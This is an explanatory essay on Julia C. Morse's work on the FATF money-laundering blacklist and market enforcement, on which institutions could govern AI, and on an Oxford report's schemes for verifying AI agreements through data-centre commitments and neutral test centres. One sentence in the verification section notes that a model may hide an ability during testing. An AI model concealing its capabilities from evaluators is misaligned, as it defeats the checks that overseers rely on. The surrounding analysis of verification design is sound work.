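# Julia C. Morse on international institutions and the verification of AI agreements

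## Julia C. Morse and how a financial blacklist changes what states do

Julia C. Morse is a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who studies how international institutions get states to follow rules. In her main case, a small body in Paris with no power to punish anyone publishes a list of countries whose laws against money laundering and terrorist financing fall short. Banks elsewhere grow wary of customers from those countries, and the governments change their laws to get off the list. Morse calls this market enforcement. Since 2023 she has also worked on international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), in a chapter for Microsoft and in two Oxford reports with many co-authors. AI rules raise the same problem, because governments can agree to them but no higher authority can make them comply.

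Morse started her career in government. Her curriculum vitae, Morse (2024), lists a job as a counterintelligence analyst at the FBI from 2005 to 2008 and work at the State Department in 2010 and 2011, partly on the sanctions team of the US mission to the United Nations. In 2017 she finished a doctorate at Princeton under Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of why states cooperate without a world government. The Oxford Martin School, which hosts her as a visiting fellow at its AI Governance Initiative, lists her as an associate professor, though older UC Santa Barbara pages still say assistant.

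Morse's ties to industry matter when reading her work. She spoke at a Microsoft workshop on AI and global governance in 2023, wrote a chapter for the company the next year, spoke at a related dinner in Seoul, and in 2024 still listed "ongoing engagement" with Microsoft. She also advises Castellum.AI, a sanctions and money-laundering compliance company. Most of her finance research came before the Microsoft work, but Microsoft published her AI chapter and, as a large AI company, has a stake in the rules.

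### A body that cannot punish

States cooperate through formal international organisations and informal institutions. Formal organisations are based on treaties. Examples are the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Informal institutions, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, have no treaty or legal status. Their member governments meet, agree on something and then carry it out at home.

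The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an informal body. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden 2022), a review of Morse's book by a former US Treasury official, recounts that the G7 set it up in 1989, with 16 members, to go after drug money. A year later it issued 40 recommendations on what a country's laws should contain, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 its members expanded its work to include terrorist financing. When Zerden wrote, it had 39 member countries and a staff of 65. Nine regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 economies, most of which had no say in writing them.

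None of this is legally binding. Unlike the UN Security Council, the FATF cannot order sanctions. It calls on its members to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran but cannot require them to. For almost every other country it names, it does not ask banks to cut off any business.

Governments were slow to act without the blacklist. In a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), Morse said that the September 2001 attacks were funded with between $300,000 and $500,000, most of it sent through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged. Fewer than ten countries had a law against financing terrorism that year. The Security Council and others took up the issue at once, but the laws that followed had large gaps. By 2009 only about 20 countries had what she counts as a strong law, and about six years later more than 100 did. She argues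 that the increase came from the list that the FATF began to publish in February 2010.

### From a list to a law

The process starts with the FATF's standards. One of them, the "know your customer" rule, requires banks to check who a client is, understand the client's business, and look harder at riskier clients. Officials from other governments then visit a country and grade it on each standard, from fully compliant down to non-compliant. A country with enough failing grades automatically becomes eligible for listing. It gets some time to show progress, and if it shows too little, the FATF names it publicly.

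Most of these countries go on what is commonly called the grey list, for governments that have promised to fix their shortcomings. The black list is for the worst cases. For years the grey list appeared under a title about "improving global compliance", which sounds like an offer of help. Morse thinks the mild wording was deliberate, because members wanted to avoid the political consequences of openly sanctioning one another.

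The penalty comes from banks' existing need to identify risky customers. Regulators fine banks for letting dirty money through, and by Morse's figure these fines totaled close to $2 billion in 2021. Standard Chartered was fined $1.1 billion in a single case, which also covered sanctions breaches. But no regulator can tell banks exactly which customers are risky. A customer's country is easy to put into a risk model, and the FATF list gives a yes or no for each country, backed by an official body.

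For a business in a listed country, foreign payments take longer and cost more. Some foreign banks decide that a small, risky market is not worth the checking and close their accounts there. Costs also rise for trade finance and for migrants sending money home. Local banks then lobby, unusually, for stricter regulation of themselves, because they want their country off the list. The government has little room to bargain because, as Zerden notes from the book, the FATF never ordered the banks to do anything and so cannot make them stop. To get off the list, the government has to pass the laws and satisfy the FATF that the listed faults are gone.

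The Philippines and Thailand are the book's two main case studies. Bank lending to the Philippines hardly changed when the country first went on the grey list, but it dropped sharply once the FATF threatened a worse listing. The remittance industry, which part of the country's growth depends on, pushed for new legislation.

### Do listed countries really pay?

Morse makes two claims that need separate evidence: that listing changes laws, and that banks are the reason.

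The evidence on laws looks very strong at first. In 2009, about 20 percent of the countries that the FATF never listed already had a strong law on terrorist financing, while none of the countries it later listed did. Listed countries then overtook the others. Morse estimates that after 60 months a listed country has an almost 100 percent chance of having such a law, compared with around 25 percent for an unlisted country. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, moved more slowly than many listed countries. She also says that listed countries are "eight times more likely" to adopt a strong law. This figure presumably compares how fast countries adopt, since the ratio of the two percentages is only about four.

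However, a listed country also receives a written account of what it must fix, and faces years of monitoring and embarrassment. Any of these could lead it to pass a law even if no bank changed its behaviour. Turkey's foreign bank lending, for example, fell while it was on the list, but the FATF was also threatening to suspend its membership, and Morse herself says this threat was part of why the government acted. Her better evidence for the role of banks is that the countries quickest to comply were those for which cross-border banking mattered most.

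*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) tests this directly and reports that international banks moved resources away from listed states. Morse used quarterly figures from 2010 to 2015 on what banks owe across borders. Her regression compares each country with itself over time, controlling for a general time trend and for earlier values of inflation, growth, debt and similar measures. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14 percent in these cross-border liabilities, which is large compared with the median fall of about 10 percent during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

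In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) re-examined this result and came to doubt the whole market explanation. In the finished version, they note that many countries lack data on the control variables, so Morse's estimate rests on ten of 47 countries and 656 of 3,288 quarterly observations. When they dropped the controls but kept her sample, the effect remained. When they then included every country with banking data, 47 listed and 88 never listed, the effect shrank to 2.3 percent and they could not distinguish it from zero.

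They also extended the data to 2020 and used a newer method designed for countries that enter the list at different dates. They found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. These results are weaker evidence against Morse than they seem. For quarterly bank liabilities, the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 35 percent to a rise of roughly 26 percent, so Morse's 14 percent is well within that range. The simple regression on the full sample is stronger evidence against her finding because its margin of error is narrow, but it is the kind of method that the two authors criticise.

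Newer evidence again tends to support Morse. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) used an algorithm to pick control variables from a large set of economic data. They also looked for a sudden break in financial flows on the date the FATF publishes its decision. With the first method, inflows to a grey-listed country fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. With the second, the break at publication was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The changes in outflows were smaller and less consistent.

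Lagarda and Verastegui blame earlier null results on annual data and on banks that react during the evaluation, before any listing. The objection to annual data does not apply fully to Case-Ruchala and Nance, who also had quarterly figures. But Lagarda and Verastegui also cite a 2016 study of payment messages between banks, by Collin and colleagues, in which grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments and sent about as many as before. Two different kinds of data therefore show the same lopsided pattern, as one would expect if foreign banks were turning away new business from listed countries. Listing probably does cost countries money, but it is doubtful that it costs the average country anything like the 14 percent in the 2019 article.

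### When the mechanism works

In her article, Morse names two conditions for a blacklist to change what states do. The body publishing the list must be a credible judge of state behavior, and the listed states must be competing for money from the market. Her account of banks and their regulators adds a third condition, that private firms need their own reason to act on the list.

**A credible list.** The FATF is credible partly because it lists its members' friends. Zerden, drawing on the book, writes that at least 18 official US allies have appeared on the grey list. A European Union blacklist failed in 2019 because it lacked support. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft that February naming 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and some US territories, as OCCRP's *Despite Laundromats, EU to Nix Dirty Money Blacklist* (2019) reported. The US Treasury attacked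 the method and told financial institutions to ignore the list, according to World Politics Review's *How the EU Can Take On Dirty Money*, and the British government lobbied against it from inside the EU. In March the member states rejected it unanimously. They said the Commission had not drawn it up transparently or respected the listed countries' right to be heard, according to the law firm Willkie's *European Council rejects draft list of high-risk anti-money laundering jurisdictions* (2019).

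In *The E.U. tried to blacklist countries at high risk for money laundering*, Morse wrote at the time that the FATF has both technical expertise and the backing of powerful economies, and that the Commission's list failed because two of the world's largest financial sectors opposed it. The case fits her theory but tests only part of it, because the list failed before banks had a chance to use it, and nobody learned whether they would have. It does show how much the market's power depends on governments. Banks act on the FATF list because their regulators may fine them if they miss dirty money, and they lose that reason when the US Treasury tells them to disregard a list. The Commission nonetheless continued to blacklist countries. In December 2025, Prokopenko (2025) reported that it had added Russia to its own list of high-risk countries.

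Case-Ruchala and Nance asked people in the compliance business how banks choose their clients and found that the FATF list is one of a great many. One compliance officer, whom they quote from earlier research, described 35 pages of list titles, twelve to a page. Large banks also buy detailed files on individual customers from specialist companies, and a label for a whole country is crude by comparison. The standard questionnaire that a group of 13 global banks recommends for vetting other banks has 107 questions, of which nine mention the FATF and none is about its lists.

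They argue that governments comply anyway because officials, scholars and bankers all believe that listing hurts, and they call this belief a "rational myth". This is less of a refutation than it first appears, because a finance minister who fears the banks will pass the law whether or not the fear is justified. Listing can therefore still lead to new laws even if the average harm is zero. But the threat lasts only as long as ministers do not check whether listing does any harm.

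Morse has since joined her critics, Case-Ruchala and Nance, to study how listing affects banks' decisions. She lists a working paper with them, "Signal, Noise, or Something in Between", whose title suggests that her 2019 answer did not settle the question.

The best-supported condition is that the listed state needs foreign money. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Averages over all listed countries would then hide an effect on some of them, which may be part of why the studies disagree. Blacklisting also puts little pressure on a state that is rich, closed or too important for banks to drop.

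### A law and its use

Almost all the success Morse documents is in getting laws passed, which does not mean states apply them. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96 percent of states comply fully or largely with the FATF's demand to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked records show banks and law firms around the world serving tax evaders, corrupt officials and criminals. When researchers approached banks in field experiments to test how well they screened customers, many banks failed to screen them properly, and wealthy countries were among the worst.

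The book does not try to measure whether the FATF's rules reduce crime. Zerden considers this its main gap and notes that Morse acknowledges it. In her talk, Morse said that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing go on to have fewer and less deadly attacks, but that this is only a correlation, because a government that passes such a law may already be worried about terrorism and doing much else to prevent it. There is no good data on money laundering. The FATF has tried to shift its evaluations from the content of laws to how well they work, and the round that began in late 2025 puts more weight on effectiveness. Evaluators will find effectiveness harder to grade because, as Morse points out, governments do not agree on what an effective law looks like.

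The harms are easier to see, and they fall unevenly. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that the FATF has listed over the years. Only three of the countries on the list at the time of writing were in the Global North. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each, and for a while no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru, although Morse attributes only part of this retreat to money-laundering rules. She said several times that the problem is hard to fix because whoever relies on markets to punish countries cannot control how severe the punishment is or when it ends. Lagarda and Verastegui's figures support this, since only 40 to 70 percent of the effect reverses after a country leaves the grey list.

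## Which kind of international institution AI needs

Morse's main text on which kind of institution AI needs is *The Building Blocks of Global Governance*, a chapter in a volume that Microsoft published in May 2024. She compares the FATF with older, more formal bodies to work out when each would suit AI, and does not think that AI simply needs a copy of the FATF. She prefers to start small and without a treaty. Microsoft has a stake in how AI is governed and could easily accept this approach, but her preference also follows from her earlier work on finance.

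### What the existing bodies are good for

Morse adopts Keohane's idea that states create international institutions to improve information, increase the consequences of breaking rules, and make cooperation easier.

Her main example of an institution that provides information is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate science for governments. When scientists and officials called for such a panel in 1988, it was still unclear how far human activity was causing global warming. Each report brought governments closer to agreement, and because the reports are public, they also reached citizens and companies. However, building such a broad consensus is slow, and a government that does not want to act can say it is waiting for the result.

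The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has no power to punish countries that break its rules, but they can still face penalties. It sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well countries meet them. The United States and the European Union run their own checks based on those standards and may restrict flights from countries that do badly. Morse thinks the FATF goes a step further, because private banks impose the penalty.

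Cooperation gets easier when the same officials meet every year and a permanent staff keeps the expertise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, helps developing countries with nuclear technology and radiation safety. This help is part of a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons let inspectors account for their nuclear material and install cameras, and in return get technology they could not otherwise have.

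The IAEA can also report a state to the UN Security Council, which makes it the strongest of these bodies on paper. The case of North Korea shows how little this power can achieve. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply. According to UN News, in *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test*, the Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had announced a nuclear test. Morse's chapter dates the sanctions earlier, but the longer delay strengthens her point that legal powers do little when the great powers must first agree to use them and the target thinks its security is at stake.

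### Morse's rule for choosing

Morse wants governments to first ask which problem between them is most urgent. If they disagree about whether AI is dangerous, they need something like the IPCC. If they agree on the risks and good practice would be enough to avoid them, they need a standard-setter like the Basel Committee, in which central bankers and regulators write rules for banks. Because no treaty fixes those rules, the committee was able to revise them by 2011, three years after the financial crisis. If governments agree on the risks but expect some countries to ignore the standards, Morse suggests the FATF or ICAO model, in which outsiders enforce the standards.

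The IAEA does not fit this rule, for reasons Morse gives in her history of the agency. States accepted its inspectors because American and Soviet interests happened to align and because the nuclear technology they were offered in return was worth the intrusion. An AI inspectorate would need a similar bargain.

The rule is sensible, but governments will not agree on which situation they are in. A government that plans to ignore the standards has an incentive to claim that the science is unsettled and that a panel should study it first. Morse answers that several bodies can work at once, with one assessing risks, another setting standards and a third spreading the technology. For the scientific part, the United Nations now has a panel on AI, though Rondeaux (2026), in *AI Has a New Global Referee*, took its creation as a sign that the whole discussion is still at an early stage.

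Morse draws five lessons for AI, and the first is to settle the objective. She also thinks powerful countries have to lead. The IAEA, ICAO and the FATF all succeeded because of support from countries like the United States, and whoever moves early will have more influence over the rules.

She also advises governments to treat early agreements as drafts. Most institutions gain authority over time, so governments can begin with a matter on which they broadly agree, such as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, and leave military AI for later. They do not need to agree on definitions first. Countries have negotiated 13 international agreements against particular kinds of terrorism without defining terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council ordered all states to legislate against terrorism, also without defining it, while the General Assembly has spent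 more than 20 years trying to agree on a comprehensive convention.

The fourth lesson is that an institution's legal status is a poor guide to its effect, as the FATF shows. The last is that a new AI body would have to fit in among more than 400 existing institutions. Political scientists speak of a regime complex when several institutions make rules on the same issue and none has authority over the others. These institutions can hinder or help each other. For example, the Security Council has written FATF recommendations into its resolutions, and Morse thinks it could do the same for AI standards.

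### Who would enforce an AI blacklist?

Outsourced enforcement requires outsiders with a reason to punish, and Morse does not say who they would be for AI. The following thought experiment, which is not hers, is an attempt to fill that gap.

Suppose twenty governments agree that nobody may release a powerful AI model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. Their officials review how well each country enforces the rule and publish a list of countries that let developers skip the tests. Somebody then has to put pressure on the listed countries, as banks do with countries that the FATF lists.

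Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are the closest match to banks. They have accounts and billing addresses, and they can cut off a customer at once. But a provider can tell little from a customer's country about whether the customer is training a dangerous model or hosting a shop's website. To tell the difference, it would have to monitor how much computing power each customer uses and for what. It would also lose money by cutting customers off. Banks risk fines, but a cloud provider does not unless a law makes it answerable for what its customers train.

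Chip sellers have more leverage. Nvidia dominates chip design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines it depends on the Dutch company ASML to supply. If these companies refused to supply a listed country, it would hurt that country. But they lose a sale each time they refuse, and smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls. Chips also keep working for years, so a new listing would not affect the chips a country already has.

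Insurers would have their own reason to care about the list, because they pay when something goes wrong. They might charge more to cover a developer in a listed country if the list predicted losses, but there are few past disasters to test this against. Developers also need insurance only if victims can sue them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that in the United States it may be difficult even to establish the right to sue over many AI harms.

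Investors might favor countries with weak AI rules instead of avoiding them. A country with weak money-laundering laws has little to offer an honest bank, but a country that lets AI developers skip tests offers faster releases and lower costs. Investors would stay away only if they expected other countries to refuse the resulting products.

An AI list would therefore probably do little on its own. Governments would have to give firms a reason to act on it, through fines, liability or closed markets. Even then, it would work best against a smaller country that imports its chips and rents its computing power, as the FATF's list seems to work best against open economies that need foreign money. It could stop developers from moving to countries with lenient rules, but it would do much less to restrain the countries where the leading developers already are.

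### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose the kind of law that such a list would need. The group of twelve, which includes two people from Microsoft, wants states to create an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO, the FATF and the UN's shipping agency. The organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country has the agreed rules on civilian AI and enforces them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

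National regulators would deal directly with the companies. In the report's sketch, a government would require licences for models that take more than about 10²⁴ computing operations to train, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm and would have to report customers who train the most powerful models. A data centre that broke these rules could lose its licence. This would give cloud providers the motive they lacked in the thought experiment, though it would come from the state.

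Punishing another country also hurts the country that does it, so each government would rather leave it to the others. The proposal also has a clever answer to this old problem. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should get its certificate only if its own law already contains the trade bans. Punishment then becomes the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could still unravel if one large market left and others followed.

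The import ban would be hard to apply. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, but physical goods made with the help of AI would be hard to control too. A customs officer who inspects a car cannot see which AI model helped to design its brakes. A ban on AI services sold directly to customers would be easier to enforce than one covering whole supply chains.

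Morse groups ICAO with the FATF, but the difference between them matters a great deal for AI. ICAO's standards have force because governments close their airspace, and the FATF's because banks protect themselves. AI looks closer to aviation, since governments can close a market to AI products while firms have little reason of their own to avoid a country. But cooperation is easier in aviation. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests mostly coincide in civil aviation, whereas in AI a country may suspect that inspectors are after its companies' secrets. This is one reason Trager and colleagues leave inspections of the leading companies to those companies' own governments.

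### How much the nuclear comparison can teach

Morse returned to these models in an April 2025 talk at Oxford. In the abstract, published by the Oxford Martin School as *Back to the future* (2025), she observes that people choose a model to match their worry. Those who fear an arms race borrow from nuclear institutions, and those who worry about uncertainty want a scientific panel. But she adds that every institution came out of particular political opportunities and constraints, many of which fit AI badly. The talk changes her emphasis more than her view, since the chapter had already described each body as a product of its historical moment.

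The dispute is sharpest over the comparison with nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as an example for AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), two security scholars, reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly as a weapon. They add that a state either has a nuclear bomb or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Their most important argument is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, scarce materials that a few states can withhold from everyone else. Chips come closest, but buyers smuggle them, competitors will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards bodies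 such as ICAO.

This argument is strong against a system meant to keep a technology away from most of the world, but weaker against market enforcement, which only has to make business slower and more expensive. Smuggled chips presumably cost more too, and Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls gain time. It is harder to know whether higher costs would change a government's mind, because slowing down a leading AI industry is a larger sacrifice than passing a money-laundering law is for most governments.

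Horowitz and Kahn also raise a difficulty for Morse's suggestion to start with biological weapons. They take seriously the fear that AI could help unskilled people build such weapons, but in June 2025 they still thought it uncertain whether the danger was real. Governments that all oppose biological weapons can still disagree about how much an AI model adds to the risk, and they need some agreement about that to set a rule on testing models. By Morse's own rule, governments that disagree in this way need a scientific panel before they need a blacklist.

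Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology and defends the comparison. She agrees that the two technologies differ greatly, and she reports that many scholars think it wrong to copy any single institution. But she thinks most scholarly uses of nuclear history do not depend on close similarity. Scholars take concepts such as deterrence from that history, learn from its failures, and cite its boldest plans to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously.

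The most relevant failure is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If the leading AI countries designed a certification scheme, their rivals could similarly see it as an attempt to lock in those countries' dominance.

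Horowitz and Kahn object to using nuclear history as a blueprint, while Hatz mostly defends it as a source of lessons, so they are partly talking about different things. Morse's position is compatible with both. She uses the IAEA to show what intrusive inspections require, and she gives no indication that AI meets those requirements today.

### What a small club would gain and lose

In her August 2025 essay *Information Fragmentation and Global Governance in Hard Times*, Morse asks how international institutions cope when their members are deadlocked and false information spreads easily. She thinks formal organisations cope badly. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to work since 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. Countries brought 92 trade disputes to the organisation from 2015 to 2019 and only 28 from 2020 to 2023, a fall of about 60 percent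 in the yearly average. One of her lessons from the year before was that AI rules need leadership from powerful countries. She now writes that the countries behind the postwar order are electing leaders who distrust international cooperation, which casts doubt on whether they will provide that leadership.

Informal institutions do better in her account. Their standards are not binding, so governments will accept more detailed ones. The Security Council's 2001 order on terrorism gave little detail on what laws against terrorist financing should contain, and the FATF supplied the specifics. Informal bodies are also poor targets for disinformation, because fake news spreads best when its subject is sensational and few people have heard of technical committees.

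This last argument may not apply to AI. Morse infers it from the kinds of false stories that spread, and her main example is the FATF. AI is in the news every day, and a committee that could keep a popular product off the market would not stay obscure for long.

Morse's larger worry is legitimacy, meaning whether an institution deserves to have its rules accepted. An institution can earn outcome legitimacy by solving problems, and process legitimacy by making decisions inclusively, openly and democratically. Morse finds that informal bodies often do well on outcomes and worse on process. They have few members, rarely make rules in public, and can start work without any parliament ratifying a treaty. She does not say which kind of legitimacy should take priority.

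The trade-off would be steep for AI. If ten governments, home to the main chip makers and AI developers, agreed on safety tests, they could set exact thresholds within months and change them whenever models improved. That would hardly be possible under a treaty with 190 parties. Every other country would live with the results without a vote, as most of the economies under the FATF's standards already do. Citizens of the ten countries would have little say either, since their parliaments might not see the rules until they had to turn them into law. The companies would probably have more influence than either group because they know the most about the models. Trager and colleagues call industry capture a constant concern for standards bodies.

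Morse mentions in a note a less demanding test from Keohane, which an institution passes if it does better than any feasible alternative, including having no institution. A club with poor procedures could pass if the only feasible alternative is no AI rules. But an alternative with better procedures may be feasible. Trager and colleagues would let a small group start the institution and then admit more members, with board seats for civil society and for states without leading AI companies. Morse suggests having the Security Council or the General Assembly endorse new standards. That would help less, because it would give the rules more authority but the countries outside the club would still have had no part in writing them.

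Excluding countries can also make the rules less effective. A small state that needs foreign chips may follow the club's standards even if it dislikes them, but a large state that can make its own chips can refuse, as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan. The club's list would then not constrain that state's developers.

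## How states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement

Every institution in Morse's comparison needs a way to find out who is breaking the rules. The FATF's reviewers can read a country's laws and question its officials. An AI agreement might instead limit what happens on chips inside a guarded building, and an outsider would see only the building's walls, cooling equipment and power lines.

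*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Morse is 14th of its 27 authors, who are listed roughly in order of contribution. The paper does not identify which parts are hers, and it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so its conclusions are not evidence of her own views.

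### Showing compliance while keeping secrets

Two countries may both prefer that neither trains a dangerous AI model, and still both train one because each fears the other will do it secretly. Verification can reduce that fear. The state that shows its compliance is called the Prover, and the state that checks is called the Verifier. Under many agreements, each country would have to be both.

States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades working out how to check compliance. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without formal checks, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect that states may want strong checks for AI, because its strategic value could be very high.

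But checks expose secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus against him. An AI data centre may hold a company's most valuable trade secrets or an army's plans. It is also hard for a country to prove that no secret team is working on an AI capability, though it can prove it has one by demonstrating it. Counting a scarce input such as chips helps, because the more of a country's chips inspectors can account for, the fewer are left for hidden work.

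Harack and colleagues deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so checking only the biggest sites is not enough. They also assume that better algorithms may quickly get more out of the same chips, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. They are more optimistic about hardware, assuming that specialised AI chips will keep a significant advantage over the chips in gaming computers. If that gap closed, inspectors would have to track far more chips.

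### Which agreements states could check

The Oxford report sorts possible agreements into five families and gives a verdict on examples from each.

| Family | Example | Checkable today (2025)? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
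| Pool resources | Working together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits in the first two rows come from the risk of misuse. A country that sends chips abroad can confirm that they arrived, but it has to trust the recipient not to resell them or use them against it. Joint projects are easier to check because members of a shared institution can normally see where their resources go. The European Coal and Steel Community gave its members this information about industries that mattered a great deal to their security.

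Better technology would make the biggest difference to rules on data centres, changing the verdict on them from "no" to "yes". The "yes" depends on a scheme that nobody was known to have built when Harack and colleagues wrote.

### Checking a data centre without seeing the data

AI systems need data, algorithms and compute, meaning the specialised chips that do the calculations. It is very hard to prove that nobody has copied a file or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few companies make the best ones.

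Rival states would struggle to trust a monitoring device inside a chip, because advanced chips are so complex that inspectors cannot check the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might also have to reveal trade secrets, and new chips would take years to replace the old ones. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in simple devices outside the chip, for example in network equipment. Countries could make these together in older factories, perhaps after only several months of focused work.

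In their main scheme, inspectors from both sides first check the equipment in the Prover's data centre, and cameras and other sensors then monitor it for tampering. The new network devices compute a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data that passes through them. The Verifier gets the strings, while the Prover keeps the data. Nobody can work out the data from a string, but if the Prover later changes the data, the string no longer matches.

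Later, the Prover encrypts the data and sends it to a second data centre that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor, preferably in a neutral country. Computers there check the data against the strings. If the data matches, it is the same data the Prover used in the original work. The computers then run the Verifier's tests on it, give both sides the results and delete the data.

Suppose a treaty bans training AI models on certain data about biological weapons. The Prover brings the records of a training run, and the Verifier brings a program that looks for the banned data. The Verifier learns whether the run passed, but not what else the model learned from or how it works. The Prover does not learn exactly what the program looks for, since knowing this would help the Prover hide banned data next time. But the Prover can inspect enough of the code, and test the hidden parts, to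 satisfy itself that the program is not stealing its secrets.

Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while a program runs and can prove which program ran. This feature could produce the strings without new network devices. States could use both methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

People use AI models so often that a Verifier could not test every exchange closely. It could pick a random sample after it has received the strings, when the Prover can no longer change the data. Sampling is better at catching widespread cheating than a single dangerous request. If one exchange in a hundred broke the rules, a sample of 500 would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing them all. If only one in a million did, the sample would almost certainly miss them, and Harack and colleagues warn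 that even a small amount of use might help someone make a biological weapon.

Sometimes an automatic test will give an unclear answer and a person will have to look. The Prover cannot erase what that person remembers afterwards, as it could with a computer. One suggestion in the report is for the assessor to send out only a yes or a no, possibly with a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. In the most extreme version, assessors would live in isolation for years afterwards, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

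### How close is a working system?

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a broader system would take one to three years of intense effort. These estimates look optimistic because the scheme needs the neutral data centre, and Harack and colleagues concede in the same report that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one or how long it would take. They also note that experts did not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities. The neutral centre would be an especially attractive target because it would handle both sides' secrets.

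Even a secure centre could miss violations. The strings prove that the data is genuine, but the tests still have to detect a violation, and a model may hide an ability during testing. The scheme also cannot, on its own, check AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, which is a large gap now that AI agents do so much of their work with such tools. It does not cover chips that a country has not declared either, so the Verifier would still need satellites, intelligence and records of chip sales to look for them.

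Other researchers also think that much of the engineering remains undone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. Inspectors would then see more, which the Oxford scheme tries to avoid. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They noted that researchers had proposed many kinds of checks but had not worked out how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. Many practical questions were also unexamined, which made feasibility hard to judge. The three studies are not fully independent, because Scher is also an author of the Oxford report and Miles Brundage worked on both that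 report and Baker's.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what could be done sooner. She reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check nuclear programmes and describes AI versions of three in detail. She rates a public database of news, research papers and chip shipments as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reports by AI companies a medium rating. Mandatory lists of all the hardware in a data centre get a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand them.

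The Oxford scheme begins with roughly such a list, but the two studies disagree less than this suggests, because Krawec is judging what people could set up soon, while Harack and colleagues ask what states could check if they had the political will. Krawec's database could not show what a data centre computes, but it might help with undeclared chips by revealing a data centre that a government had failed to mention.

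### Why weapons are harder

Drones are harder to monitor than data centres, which stay in one place where inspectors can return to them. A drone moves, may be destroyed, and can get new software the day after an inspection. Almost any detail of its design could also help an enemy defend against it, so armies have strong reasons to keep inspectors away.

Harack and colleagues consider several ways around this. A state could show that a weapon's AI has no access to the firing mechanism, or that its computer is too weak for full autonomy, but either would reveal the design. It could try to prove that a weapon contains an approved AI model and no other, but this would require hardware that was not known to exist. Or the weapon could record its actions for neutral experts to check later. Recording needs no speculative technology, but the experts would learn about military operations. Waiting several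 years before the check would reduce that risk for the Prover, but it would also make the check less useful to the Verifier.

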